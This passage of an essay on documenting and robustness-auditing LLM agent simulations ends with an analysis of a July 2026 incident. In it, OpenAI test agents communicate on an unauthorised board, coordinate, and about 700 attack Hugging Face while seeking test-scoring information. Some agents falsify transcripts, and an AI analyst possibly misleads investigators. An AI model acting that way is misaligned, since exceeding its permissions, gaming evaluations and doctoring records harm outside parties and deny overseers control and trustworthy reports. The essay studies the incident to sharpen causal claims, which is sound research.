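This is hard to follow when the program calls a language model. If the six tank agents were simple scripts, the submodels element could contain a rule that a reader can turn into code, such as "If it is your turn and the tank holds at least 10 litres, draw 10." For language-model agents, the entry might be "The agent reads the notice board and decides whether to draw." That is accurate, but it doesn't specify how many posts the agent sees, their order, the wording of the question in the prompt, or what the software does if the agent replies "I'd rather wait and see."

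An ODD description can include all this, but ODD has no headings for it, so it is easy to leave out. *YuLan-OneSim* (2025), for example, describes a simulator that asks users what they want, converts their answers into an ODD description and generates a simulation from it. According to *ODD+LLM* (Downes, Milletich and Hirst, 2026), these descriptions cover the types of agents and how they interact, but not which model runs, how the software assembles the model's context or how it interprets the output. Code templates and configuration files specify those details later.

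### Five more blocks

Downes and colleagues keep ODD's seven elements and add five blocks:

- **A, architecture:** what an agent remembers, how it stores and retrieves memories, which actions and tools it has, and who can see its messages.
- **B, identity:** the agent's persona, including the exact text, and whether it changes during the run.
- **C, inference:** the exact version of every model, the provider, the dates of access and settings such as temperature, which controls how random the output is. Models that judge the results need an entry too.
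- **D, behavioural submodel:** a record for each *call site*, a point in the code where the simulation queries a language model.
- **E, validation:** the number of runs, how much they varied, and which rewordings, controls and comparisons with people the researchers tried.

Block D serves the same purpose as ODD's submodels element. In the notation c = φ(τ, ρ), y ~ M(· | c), block C describes the model M. Block D describes φ, which builds the context c, and ψ, which turns the output y into an action.

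Downes and colleagues fill in a record for their own version of the naming game, in which agents choose between the letters M and Q. The table shows a condensed version of that record.

| Item | Entry for the naming game |
|---|---|
| Inputs | The agent's recent interactions, its score and the two letters |
| Output | One letter |
| Fixed text | The model is observing a game between two players and predicts what Player 1 will choose |
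| Prompt assembly | Instructions first, then the history as a table, then the question |
| Memory | The last five interactions, most recent first, with nothing older |
| Options | Both letters, in a new random order for each call |
| Parsing | Take the word after the label "CHOICE". If that fails, take the last line that consists of a valid letter |
| Retries | Up to three more calls with the same prompt |
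| Final failure | The software picks a letter at random, and other agents see it as an ordinary choice |
| Failure rate | 127 of about 32,000 calls, or 0.4% |

Even this short record shows that the model predicts what someone else will do, rather than playing the game itself, and that the software treats the prediction as a move. Readers would not learn this from the phrase "agents play a naming game".

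The blocks also collect much of the evidence needed to assign the four causal labels. Block B and the fixed text in block D show what people supplied, and block E has an item for controls without social contact, such as an isolated-agent baseline. No item covers whether a person steered the agents during the run. This omission may matter little in a closed simulation, but a study of a platform like Moltbook would have to add such an item.

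### Rebuilding the naming game

To find out how much such details matter, Downes and colleagues rebuilt the naming game from its published account. They made a baseline and seven variants that each changed one choice, and ran every version 20 times with 24 agents. All versions used Claude Sonnet 4.6, which the original study did not use.

| Version | Runs in which M won | Average rounds to converge |
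|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 35% | 16.1 |
| History written as a narrative | 45% | 15.6 |
| History in a data format (JSON) | 30% | 17.6 |
| Oldest interaction first | 45% | 19.9 |
| Score for the whole game, not the last five interactions | 35% | 14.9 |
| Different method of pairing agents | 55% | 19.4 |
| Random letter after an unreadable reply, without retries | 35% | 15.3 |
| First-person wording | 100% | 5.3 |

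Only the last version clearly differs from the baseline. It tells the model that it is playing the game instead of observing it. With that change alone, M won all 20 runs, up from 7 of 20, and the agents converged three times as fast.

The original researchers had specified the observer wording, so this doesn't refute their result. It shows what can happen when someone rebuilding a system misses a documented instruction. The mistake would be easy to make, because it is natural to write a player's prompt in the first person.

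The other six variants showed no change beyond the noise, but that is weak evidence that the details they changed don't matter. With 20 runs per version, a researcher would miss a true change from 35% to 65% about half the time.

A test on single agents is more sensitive. Downes and colleagues gave the model invented histories and asked for its next choice 300 times per history. As in the original study, they compared mirror-image histories of two failures to see whether the model leaned towards one letter. It leaned towards M by 20 percentage points in the baseline, but towards Q by 4 points with the history in JSON and by 24 points with first-person wording. Two other variants changed only the pairing or the handling of unreadable replies. They used the same prompt as the baseline and gave leans of 26 and 23 points towards M, so noise accounts for a few points but hardly for the 24-point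 shift with JSON. The format of the history seems to affect how an agent responds, even though 20 runs showed no effect on the group.

Oddly, the lean doesn't predict which letter wins. First-person agents leaned towards Q, but M won every run. Baseline agents leaned towards M, but Q won 13 of 20 runs. Downes and colleagues think the baseline mismatch is probably chance. But across the seven versions with observer wording, M won only 56 of 140 runs (40%, 95% interval about 32% to 48%). If those versions are similar enough to combine, chance is a less convincing explanation, and this pair of histories probably matters less than others that arise during the game.

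The exercise also provides little evidence about whether the original finding holds for newer models. The original models showed no significant preference between M and Q before they had any history, whereas Sonnet 4.6 chose M 68% of the time. The original set-up limited replies to six tokens (short pieces of text), while the new one allowed 1,024 and asked the model to reason first. Because Downes and colleagues rebuilt the system and changed the model at once, either change could explain a difference from the original. The comparison between their own versions doesn't have this problem.

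### What 28 papers leave open

Downes and colleagues then reviewed 28 papers from 2023 to 2026 on simulations with language-model agents. For each item, they asked whether someone with only the paper and its linked materials could determine it or would have to guess. An item scored 2 if determined, 1 if partly determined and 0 if undetermined. The statement "Agents have a memory module" would score 1 at most, because it doesn't specify what enters the memory or when the software clears it.

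They conclude that no paper fully specifies its main model call, and that 77% of the scores for prompt assembly and output handling fall below "determined". The abstract describes these details as "undetermined in 77% of cases", which is too strong, because the figure includes partly determined items. The detailed scores break down as follows:

| | Determined | Partly determined | Undetermined |
|---|---|---|---|
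| Prompt assembly (170 scores) | 38% | 38% | 24% |
| Output handling (136 scores) | 4% | 28% | 68% |
| Together (306 scores) | 23% | 34% | 43% |

Reporting is weaker for output handling. Of the 27 papers to which the item applied, 23 gave no information about retries and 25 did not report how often parsing failed.

None of the papers fully specifies its main call. The standard is strict, since it requires the failure rate, which is a result that readers don't need to rebuild the call. But every paper would still fail without that requirement, because none fully stated the limit on the prompt's length and what the software removes when the prompt exceeds it.

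Downes and colleagues chose the naming game partly because its paper is well documented by current norms. But in their own review, the paper's main call scores 0.64 out of 2, below the average of about 0.9, though the paper does better on system-level items such as the agents' architecture. The naming game may therefore be a less conservative test case than they suggest.

Only one person did the scoring, so agreement between readers wasn't measured, and Downes and colleagues call the 77% indicative. They haven't yet shown that ODD+LLM helps anyone rebuild a simulation, but they propose a study in which readers reconstruct model calls from completed records.

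### A persona as a paragraph or a list

A complete record shows which choices researchers made, but not whether the result depends on them. To find that out, researchers need to run a robustness audit, changing parts of the simulation and checking whether the conclusion still holds. Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026) argue in *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* that a claim should be no stronger than its audit supports.

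One of Ye and colleagues' examples is a ten-round prisoner's dilemma. In each round, two agents choose whether to cooperate or defect. They earn 3 points each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, it earns 5 and the other gets nothing. Both agents have the persona of a strategic player who wants to maximise its payoff. The researchers wrote this persona as a paragraph, a bullet list or a table, and ran the game 30 times with each format.

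GPT-5.2 agents given a bullet list cooperated 76 percentage points less often than those given a paragraph. The same change in format made a difference of about 77 points with Claude Haiku 4.5, 36 with Gemini 2.5 Flash and 1 with DeepSeek-V3.2. A researcher who tested only DeepSeek would have concluded that the format hardly matters.

Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026) extended this work in *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations*. GPT-5.2 agents cooperated 98.2% of the time with the paragraph and 23.0% with the list, a fall of 75.2 points (95% interval 62.0 to 88.3). The difference for DeepSeek is 7.7 points, compared with about 1 before, but the new figure is the largest difference between any two of the three formats, so it may not compare the same two formats.

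They also had each model play against four simple programs, to separate an agent's own response to the format from the effect of interaction. Against these programs, switching from the paragraph to the list changed GPT-5.2's cooperation by 27 points on average, compared with 75 when two GPT-5.2 agents played each other. Interaction also increased the effect for Claude and Gemini, by 46 and 29 points, but reduced it by 9 for DeepSeek. So part of the effect for GPT-5.2 is elicited from a single agent, and playing against another GPT-5.2 agent makes it much larger. The comparison would be cleaner if more of the programs reacted to the agent. Only one does, by copying the agent's last move, while the others always cooperate, always defect or choose at random.

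A report should also give the rate of unreadable replies for each format. In the earlier paper, the software recorded a defection if it still couldn't read a reply after one retry, so a format that produced more unreadable replies would lower the cooperation rate without any agent deciding to defect. Only an enormous failure rate could explain a gap of 76 points, but a smaller gap could easily arise this way.

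### Matching the audit to the claim

Ye and colleagues classify possible changes to a simulation in the Taxonomy for Robustness Audits In LLM Simulations (TRAILS). Eight dimensions cover the simulation's design, such as the model, the agents' memory and the network that connects them. Five more cover how the software presents an unchanged design to the model, for example through formatting, wording or the order of instructions.

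How much to test depends partly on what the researcher wants to claim. The examples from the tank are invented.

| Strength of claim | Example | Audit it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Exploratory probe | Agents can invent rationing | Show that the result doesn't depend on one prompt, random seed or model |
| Mechanism claim | Low water leads agents to propose rationing | Also vary the agents, memory, rules of interaction, environment and measurement |
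| Policy claim | Water companies should publish reservoir levels to encourage saving | The strictest audit, because readers may take simulated effects for predictions |

Some changes to a simulation *should* alter the result. In another simulation by Ye and colleagues, 100 agents discuss AI regulation on a social network. Connecting like-minded agents slightly more often raised the share of interactions within the same camp from 46% to 54%. A real network might well respond the same way, so the finding limits where a claim about echo chambers applies. If reformatting the personas had caused the same rise, that would have cast doubt on the claim itself.

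Researchers using the Social Simulation Audit Card decide, before seeing the results, which changes are relevant to the claim and what would count as preserving it. The verdict can be robust, scope-limited, implementation-sensitive or inconclusive. A change with no significant effect does not by itself make a claim robust, because the study may have been too small to detect an effect.

Audits also need repeating, as the two papers by Ye and colleagues show. In the first, showing GPT-5.2 agents ten posts instead of five raised a measure of how much they interact with their own camp from 0.247 to 0.277, while changing how often agents became active had no significant effect. In the follow-up, the number of posts changed the measure by only 0.001, while the activity rate changed it by a highly significant 0.068. The follow-up compared runs that shared a random seed, which can make a real effect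 easier to detect. That might explain the new result for activity, but it less easily explains why the estimate for the number of posts almost vanished. Differences in the settings, chance, and a change in the hosted model are all possible explanations.

Audits also require many runs. Leaving aside the choice of model, TRAILS has twelve dimensions. Testing one alternative for each, one at a time, takes 13 versions including the baseline, or 1,560 runs if each version is run 30 times on each of four models. Testing every combination would take 491,520 runs. Ye and colleagues accept that no study can cover everything, and advise researchers to start with the choices most closely tied to the claimed mechanism and to list what they left untested.

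Documentation and auditing can fail separately. A study might record every setting and still have a result that disappears when someone turns a paragraph into a list, while a result that survives dozens of changes might come from a study that omits too much for anyone to rebuild it. Downes and colleagues say that TRAILS covers what to vary and ODD+LLM covers what to write down, and that TRAILS has no counterpart to their items on parsing, retries and failures.

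### Models that change or disappear

Full documentation can't guarantee that an experiment can be rerun on the same system if the model runs on another company's computers. The company can update the model without announcing it, so the same name may refer to slightly different systems in March and September. Some companies return a system fingerprint, a code that identifies the exact build. None of the 28 papers in the review recorded this fingerprint.

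Some hosting services don't reveal model fingerprints or let users set numerical precision. Downes and colleagues used one such service. They recorded their dates of access, 20 July to 10 August 2026, and the model's name, which they describe as dated, though the name they print contains no date. Readers can't confirm from this record that the model stayed the same for those three weeks.

A researcher could check whether the model changed during a study by asking it the same questions at the start and end. If a question with two possible answers gets 300 replies each time, a shift of about 8 percentage points would stand out from ordinary variation. This check would detect only changes that affect the answers to those questions.

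A hosted model's outputs can also vary without an update to the model. Downes and colleagues list batching, routing and caching among the possible causes. Researchers who rerun an experiment should therefore compare distributions of results, as Pakhomov and Nijkamp's standard does for replays.

Once a provider retires a model, nobody can rerun the original files with it, so logs become the main evidence. Ye and colleagues saved the full prompt and the model's raw reply for every decision in their prisoner's dilemma. Others can use these logs to check the parsing and recount the results, but not to test a different prompt. Models with public parameters are safer because researchers can keep a copy, though they also need to record the software and numerical precision they used.

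### The work of writing it all down

ODD's history suggests that the effort of following a reporting standard slows its adoption. According to Grimm and colleagues, an ODD description typically takes 5 to 10 pages, and more than 30 or 40 for highly complex models. Full descriptions therefore often end up in supplements, where reviewers may not read them carefully. ODD is now common in journal articles, but by 2019 the proportion of papers using it had grown significantly only in the life sciences. ODD+LLM dates from 2026, so it has no comparable history yet.

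Downes and colleagues argue that their standard adds little work because researchers have already made the choices it records. A configuration file that the simulation reads can also serve as the block D record, which avoids writing a separate description. For their own study, they needed one such file and a results section. They have not measured the burden on other authors, whose simulations may be far more complicated. To limit that burden, they ask for a full record of only the main call site, plus a short list of the others.

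The VISA protocol, developed by He, goes further in making descriptions readable by software. It replaces most of the prose with eight linked tables, four for the agents and four for the model as a whole, and adds 19 rules that a program can check. Some of these rules check whether the schedule covers the agents' functions and whether references to outside data can be resolved. He tested VISA on three simulations by other people and used the tables to rebuild two of them in a different programming language. The third passed all 19 rules but could not be rebuilt, because it relied on a proprietary software library and unavailable data. A description that passes the rules is consistent but may not match the program that was run. Downes and colleagues also note that VISA targets conventional simulations and does not cover how software assembles a prompt.

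Language models could help fill in these reports. Siebers and Frantz (2026), in *Large Language Models as Supervised Extraction Assistants*, had four models fill in a different reporting standard, RAT-RS, from a published paper. They found that models can improve the quality and consistency of reports but have notable limitations, so people still need to supervise them. A model that works only from the paper also can't recover details the paper omits. Most of the papers that Downes and colleagues reviewed don't state a retry rule, so someone would have to check that the model hadn't invented one.

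## Writing an emergence claim: the July 2026 agent incident as a test

Researchers who run a simulation can write down its settings as they choose them. When agents do something nobody planned, investigators have to reconstruct the settings afterwards, often from records somebody else kept. A fixed set of fields helps in both cases, because an empty field is easier to notice than an omission in prose.

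### The fields of a claim

The eight fields below are a synthesis. They come from different sources, most of which had other purposes.

1. **The observed pattern and its level.** The claim states what happened and whether it is true of single agents, pairs or the whole group. Krakauer and colleagues' requirement to describe both the global property and the local mechanism is the source.
2. **What people supplied.** This covers prompts, roles, tools, rewards and live steering. Most of it comes from the ODD+LLM blocks that Downes and colleagues propose. Live steering, which those blocks omit, comes from the dispute about Moltbook.
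3. **What the situation may have elicited.** Barrie and Törnberg's objection about training data is the source.
4. **The evidence for interaction.** Altmann and colleagues' comparison of joint behaviour with individual behaviour is the model here.
5. **The evidence for persistence.** This field combines *TerraLingua*'s definition of institutionalisation with the replacement tests of Marsden and colleagues.
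6. **The causal chain, with its untested links marked.** Pakhomov and Nijkamp's demand for executed counterfactuals is the source.
7. **Rival explanations and their status.** Liu's ablation procedure provides one way to exclude a rival. *If we had a misalignment warning shot*, a post on investigating models' bad behaviour, gives a reason to look for rivals at all: follow-up work has usually turned up benign explanations for behaviour that first looked alarming.
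8. **The records available.** ODD+LLM covers what a researcher should record. For events that outsiders reconstruct, Simon (2026), in *The Crowd in the Machine*, adds a distinction between the direct record, the investigators' paraphrase of it and the writer's own interpretation.

### The incident and the people who investigated it

In July 2026, OpenAI agents that were supposed to work separately on cybersecurity tests began to communicate through an unauthorised message board. Hundreds of them then attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

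The main outside account is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. Two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI's offices. They counted roughly 1,200 agents on the board, more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 agents that took part in the attack. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents in all.

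The investigators received a copy of the board and about 1,300 transcripts, which included the agents' chains of thought (the text in which a model reasons before it acts). To check coverage, they drew 100 messages at random and looked for the action that had produced each one. They estimate that they had a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board.

No outside observer of Moltbook has had anything like this. The records still have several weaknesses:

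- OpenAI found most of the transcripts by searching for agents that had used the board. They therefore contain no comparison group of agents that never found it.
- About 95% of the attacking agents ran on an unreleased research model that the investigators could not run. OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it.
- OpenAI could redact non-public information. It allowed only thirty verbatim excerpts from chains of thought, and it removed some context about how it had trained and used the research model. METR states that, apart from the redactions it points out, nothing important to its conclusions is missing.
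- Agents had falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts. The investigators found only obvious tests, but subtler changes would have been harder to notice.
- METR did not want to discourage other companies from inviting outsiders in, and says that this affected some judgement calls in drafting. It stands by its conclusions.

The most serious limitation is probably that the investigators delegated most of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, the model behind the other 5% of the attackers, because many transcripts ran to millions of tokens. According to METR, it made errors that went unnoticed for some time and often adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript it was reading. It may also have exaggerated how well the agents coordinated. METR can't rule out that it misled the investigators on purpose.

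People tend to omit this kind of detail when they retell a finding. For example, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026), a short summary by one of the investigators, gives the scope of the work and the 5% figure but does not mention the AI analysts.

### Logs, written reasoning and inference

The table separates three kinds of evidence for three questions about the incident.

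| Question | What the logs show | What the agents' reasoning suggests | What METR infers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Could one agent stop another? | An agent asked the board whether it could email the owner of a dataset, and another agent posted a veto | The first agent wrote "Clear VETO, do not email" | The first agent seems to have heeded the veto |
| Why did agents join the attack? | Over 90% of 533 agents already on the board joined | Of 100 agents that joined around the busiest hour, 97 showed interest in how their tests would be scored | Most wanted to understand the scoring |
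| Did working together help? | Agents exchanged tools, files and results | Some wrote that they were risking their own task to help the others | Single agents of similar ability probably could not have reached some of the same milestones |

Even the second column involves some interpretation, since somebody has to decide what counts as joining an attack.

The middle row is the most disputed. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) names agents' attempts to look up solutions online as a primary driver of the incident. METR thinks the agents were mainly looking for information about the scoring. Both accounts rely on what agents wrote, and the agents often gave several reasons. The AI analysts tagged 89 of the same 100 agents as looking for solutions or for records of earlier attempts. When they had to pick one main motive per agent, they chose the scoring for about 60%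 and solutions or earlier attempts for about 30%. METR did not have time to check these tags in detail.

METR also says the agents rushed to join because of a general inclination to help "peers". The analysts tagged that motive in only 21 of the 100 agents. It may have influenced many more less visibly, but the count doesn't show that.

*Model Incrimination*, a paper on finding out whether bad intent lies behind a model's behaviour, suggests using the chain of thought as a rich source of hypotheses, though it does not always reflect what drives the model. The researcher then tests each hypothesis by changing the agent's environment. Researchers have no known true reason for an action to check their findings against, so the paper relies on independent experiments that support the same conclusion. Work on the July incident has mostly stopped after forming hypotheses from the chain of thought.

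### The incident in the eight fields

**Pattern and level.** The incident contains patterns at different levels. A single agent can look for a way to cheat. Copying a convention takes two agents, and the division of labour that METR describes is a property of the group. A claim about "the agents' behaviour" does not distinguish between these levels.

OpenAI supplied the tasks, the computing budgets and a shared internal service through which agents could notice one another. The instructions limited each agent to one intended way of solving its task. METR's description of the original prompts includes no instruction to cooperate, and METR paraphrases one agent as remarking that the task didn't tell the agents to help each other.

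OpenAI also unintentionally supplied tasks that nobody could solve as instructed. The test's designers estimate that this is true of about 30% to 40% of its targets. Before the incident, 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and OpenAI found that these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the board. The expected share would be about 22% if difficulty had played no part.

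That large gap has two possible explanations. Agents may look for help because their task is hopeless, or agents with hopeless tasks may run for longer and so have more time to come across the board. OpenAI reports that agents using an exceptional amount of reasoning drove most of the incident, which fits both explanations. Giving some agents solvable tasks that take just as long would distinguish between them.

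This field should also list the safeguards that OpenAI left out. In a later evaluation, the model's tendency to compromise infrastructure fell by a factor of more than 100 when it ran with the harness and system prompt of the public ChatGPT. This is the clearest intervention in OpenAI's account, but it changed the harness and the prompt together, so their effects can't be separated. The evaluation also measured attacks on infrastructure, so it doesn't show whether a message board would have formed.

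**Interaction.** Some of the evidence for interaction is about as direct as logs can provide. On 13 July, agents began to sign messages cryptographically after cases of mistaken identity. Checking a signature requires the key that the other agent has posted, which shared training could not have supplied. METR found transcripts in which agents did check signatures.

It is somewhat harder to establish that one agent influenced what another did, but there are good examples. OpenAI describes an agent that hesitated because it thought its plan was unauthorised, then went ahead after another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. In a random sample of 30 transcripts, METR found nine agents that had received assignments traceable to one coordinating agent.

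The history of the board's mailboxes is a reason not to give the whole incident one label. On 9 July, an agent created a personal mailbox, a separate place where others could leave it messages. Nobody used it. About five hours later, another agent had the same idea because the main board had become crowded, and METR believes this agent had not seen the earlier attempt. Around eight hours after that, an agent looked at yet another agent's mailbox and copied the arrangement. The invention may well have been elicited, since the same model faced the same problem twice and found the same solution, but the spread was at least partly interaction-produced.

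An isolated-agent baseline is missing. Comparing the 1,200 agents on the board with others in the same evaluation that never found it could mislead, because the agents that found it had probably searched hardest and might have behaved worse even without it. A fair comparison would require assigning access to the board at random.

**Persistence.** OpenAI unintentionally ran something like two tests of persistence at once. In early July, it rebuilt the service after an outage and erased the board agents had been using. It then started new evaluation runs, and by 8 July the agents had set up another board.

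The institution probably did not survive. The board returned in new runs after the record was gone, which suggests that the model and the situation were enough to produce one. The new runs produced two boards within about five hours, and the founder of the larger one did not know about the smaller, as one would expect of an elicited habit. Training may also have carried the habit over, because the research model was still in training when agents used boards in May and June. In that way, a behaviour can persist in the model's parameters after every written record is gone.

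The signatures are a better candidate for an institutionalised practice. By the end of 13 July, at least 19 agents had posted keys and sent a total of 429 signed messages. Later agents rediscovered the old board and adopted their predecessors' practice of signing, which suggests that they learned it from the record itself. METR mentions this only in passing because it happened after the period OpenAI had set for the investigation. Agents also didn't always check signatures before acting on them.

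**Causal chain.** The usual account of the incident has four main links.

| Link | Evidence so far | What remains untested |
|---|---|---|
| Unsolvable tasks lead agents to look for other ways to pass | 93% of the tasks on the board were ones no model had solved | Whether long but solvable tasks have the same effect |
| The search leads agents to one another | Transcripts show agents discovering the board and starting to post | Whether they would also communicate without a reason to cheat |
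| The board leads agents to join the attack | Participation rose from about 20% to over 90% of agents on the board after one of them reported a breakthrough | How many would have attacked on their own |
| Cooperation takes the attack further | METR's judgement about the group's wider projects | How far separate agents would get with the same total computing budget |

The logs show the order of events quite well, but none of the accounts includes a test run with the board removed. METR reports that even OpenAI's researchers no longer had access to the main model. OpenAI encrypted the model and did not say it had deleted the model, so such a test may still be possible.

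**Rival explanations.** Some alternatives look weak by now, and others are wide open:

- *A person directed the attack.* OpenAI says that no human did, and nothing in METR's report suggests otherwise.
- *The agents thought the attack was part of their task.* In samples of 10 to 30 transcripts, METR's classifiers found that agents often described what they were doing as unintended. They found none that had concluded the attack was intended. A milder version remains open, because agents may have treated requests from other agents as instructions.
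- *The agents would have done the same separately.* The signatures rule this out for parts of the coordination. For the attack, nobody knows.
- *The AI analysts made a loose crowd look organised.* METR raises this possibility itself. Having people read a random sample of complete transcripts would help, though slowly.

The board, the transcripts and most of the chains of thought exist, but outsiders can't examine them. Other researchers therefore can't count the 700 attackers again or try a different definition of taking part.

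The remaining field, for elicited behaviour, is the hardest to fill, partly because OpenAI redacted some details of how it trained the main model.

### Where the tendency to open channels came from

In some of OpenAI's training tasks, an agent can delegate work to other agents and communicate with them through an approved tool. OpenAI also found rare cases in training where agents without this tool collaborated through other channels. It believes this behaviour started as a generalisation from the multi-agent tasks. On this account, the models had learned that working with other agents is useful and did so even where it was unwanted.

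As evidence, OpenAI reports that severe forms of unauthorised communication became more frequent during a training run that contributed to the research model. This shows that the behaviour grew during training, but is weaker evidence of how it began. Suppose an agent first left a note as a reminder to itself, another agent found it, and both got better scores by sharing answers. Training would then have reinforced note-sharing, and the rate would have risen in the same way even if multi-agent training had nothing to do with it. OpenAI describes such notes as a common starting point. Its post does not compare the model with one that had not been through multi-agent training, and METR's investigation did not cover the question.

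Another hypothesis is that agents that were cut off from one another may have reproduced a pattern of human crisis behaviour from their training data. When a disaster cuts people off from their usual means of communication, they tend to gather on whatever channel still works, form new groups and improvise rules. Language models are trained on many accounts of such events, along with the forums and wikis where people organise themselves.

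Simon, who studied communication in emergencies before turning to agents, sees close parallels to it in the July incident and in an earlier one in which OpenAI agents wrote to each other on a neglected wiki. He accepts that the components of the behaviour come from human material, since choosing names, replying, warning newcomers and appealing to altruism are all common online. But he thinks nobody has shown that this particular organisation arose because the models inherited a script for crises. The task, the tools and later training could have combined familiar components into something new, and he thinks OpenAI's explanation supports this more cautious view. His own comparison concerns what the agents did, so it doesn't depend on where the behaviour came from.

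His caution seems right. The research on disasters is mostly about people who lose a channel, but OpenAI had never given these agents one for the evaluation. The two incidents also involve the same company's models, so, as Simon acknowledges, they do not independently confirm a general pattern.

The two explanations are compatible, since human text could provide the repertoire and multi-agent training could make the models more likely to use it. To separate their contributions, OpenAI could compare versions of the model saved before and after multi-agent training. A researcher would place a note from another agent where each version is bound to see it, and count how often each version replies. Providing the note matters because the earlier version might be worse at finding other agents, even if it is just as likely to reply to them. If both versions replied equally often, multi-agent training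 would not be needed for that part of the behaviour. The crisis hypothesis needs a further test, comparing agents that lose a channel they have been using with agents that never had one.

Simon suggests that the board served as an external memory for agents whose own context ends with their run. He writes that establishing this would require a different comparison, between populations of agents with and without access to such a record. As with the water tank, a third population with a board that deletes each message after an hour would help separate the effect of the lasting record from the effect of contact. These comparisons would not show where the tendency to communicate came from.

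### What a root-cause investigation needs

According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR wants AI companies to log incidents systematically and investigate the most serious ones in depth. It also wants independent researchers to lead these investigations or at least review them closely.

METR asks about the behaviour itself, including which models took part, under what conditions and safeguards, how their reasoning developed, whether they deceived people or colluded, and whether they would have behaved worse in other circumstances. It also asks about the causes, including whether particular training runs reinforced the behaviour, whether it appeared suddenly, and whether the developer's planned remedies would address what produced it.

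The next table compares the access METR asks for with what it had in July and August.

| Access METR asks for | What the investigators had |
|---|---|
| Run every model involved and try to reproduce the behaviour | GPT-5.6 Sol, but not the main model |
| Complete transcripts, or the environments needed to reconstruct events | Most of the relevant transcripts, with gaps |
| Interviews with staff | Conversations with nine researchers |
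| Searches of the training data for similar incidents | Outside the agreed scope |
| For the most thorough investigations, ablations that remove parts of the training data | Outside the agreed scope |

The investigators could therefore describe the behaviour much better than they could explain it. METR had expected a similar trade-off, estimating that a full investigation could take weeks or months and that narrower ones could establish basic facts sooner.

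Ablating the training data is the most direct test of OpenAI's explanation, but also the most expensive item on the list, because a developer would have to retrain the model without the multi-agent tasks. Using a smaller model would save money, but that model might not be capable of the behaviour.

Routine logging takes far fewer resources than a single investigation and would show how often incidents happen, which a single investigation can't. METR's survey of several large developers, published in May 2026, documented 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions, but that count is little help in estimating frequency unless the companies also record how many runs they checked.

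### Three descriptions of the incident

The following sentence overclaims:

> In July 2026, OpenAI's agents spontaneously formed a society with its own leaders and laws, which decided to attack Hugging Face.

The coordinating agents gave assignments, but the records don't show that they could enforce them. Some of the "laws" were requests to wait, which other agents followed or ignored. "Decided" suggests a collective decision, but METR describes hundreds of agents switching to the attack within hours, some of them hardly explaining how it would help. A few agents refused. "Spontaneously" leaves out the unsolvable tasks, the missing safeguards and the training.

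This one underclaims:

> In July 2026, copies of the same model each did what they had learned to do in training, and they used the message board only to record it.

The claim presents OpenAI's belief about training as established and extends it to everything that happened. It also contradicts the logs, in which agents checked one another's signatures, copied one another's conventions and, in at least one case, dropped a plan after another agent objected.

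A defensible version is longer:

> In July 2026, roughly 1,200 AI agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart communicated on an unauthorised message board and acted on what they read there. About 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face. No published experiment shows how much the attack depended on the board or which part of the agents' training led them to communicate.

"Roughly" and "about" are there because the investigators reconstructed both figures. "Had meant to keep apart" makes clear that OpenAI did not design the communication, without implying that OpenAI contributed nothing to it. I would not replace "unauthorised" with "secret", since METR found that agents rarely reasoned about hiding from people.

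"Acted on what they read there" is the sentence's only causal claim, and the signatures and the veto support it without a rerun. It is not a claim that the board caused the attack. "Took part in" covers both the agents that coordinated the attack and those that joined briefly. The final clause lists the two largest gaps so that readers don't mistake a description of the incident for a claim about its mechanism.

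The sentence doesn't use the word "emergent" because it would add nothing to the more precise description already there. If someone reruns the evaluation with and without a board, the measured difference can replace the first half of the final clause.
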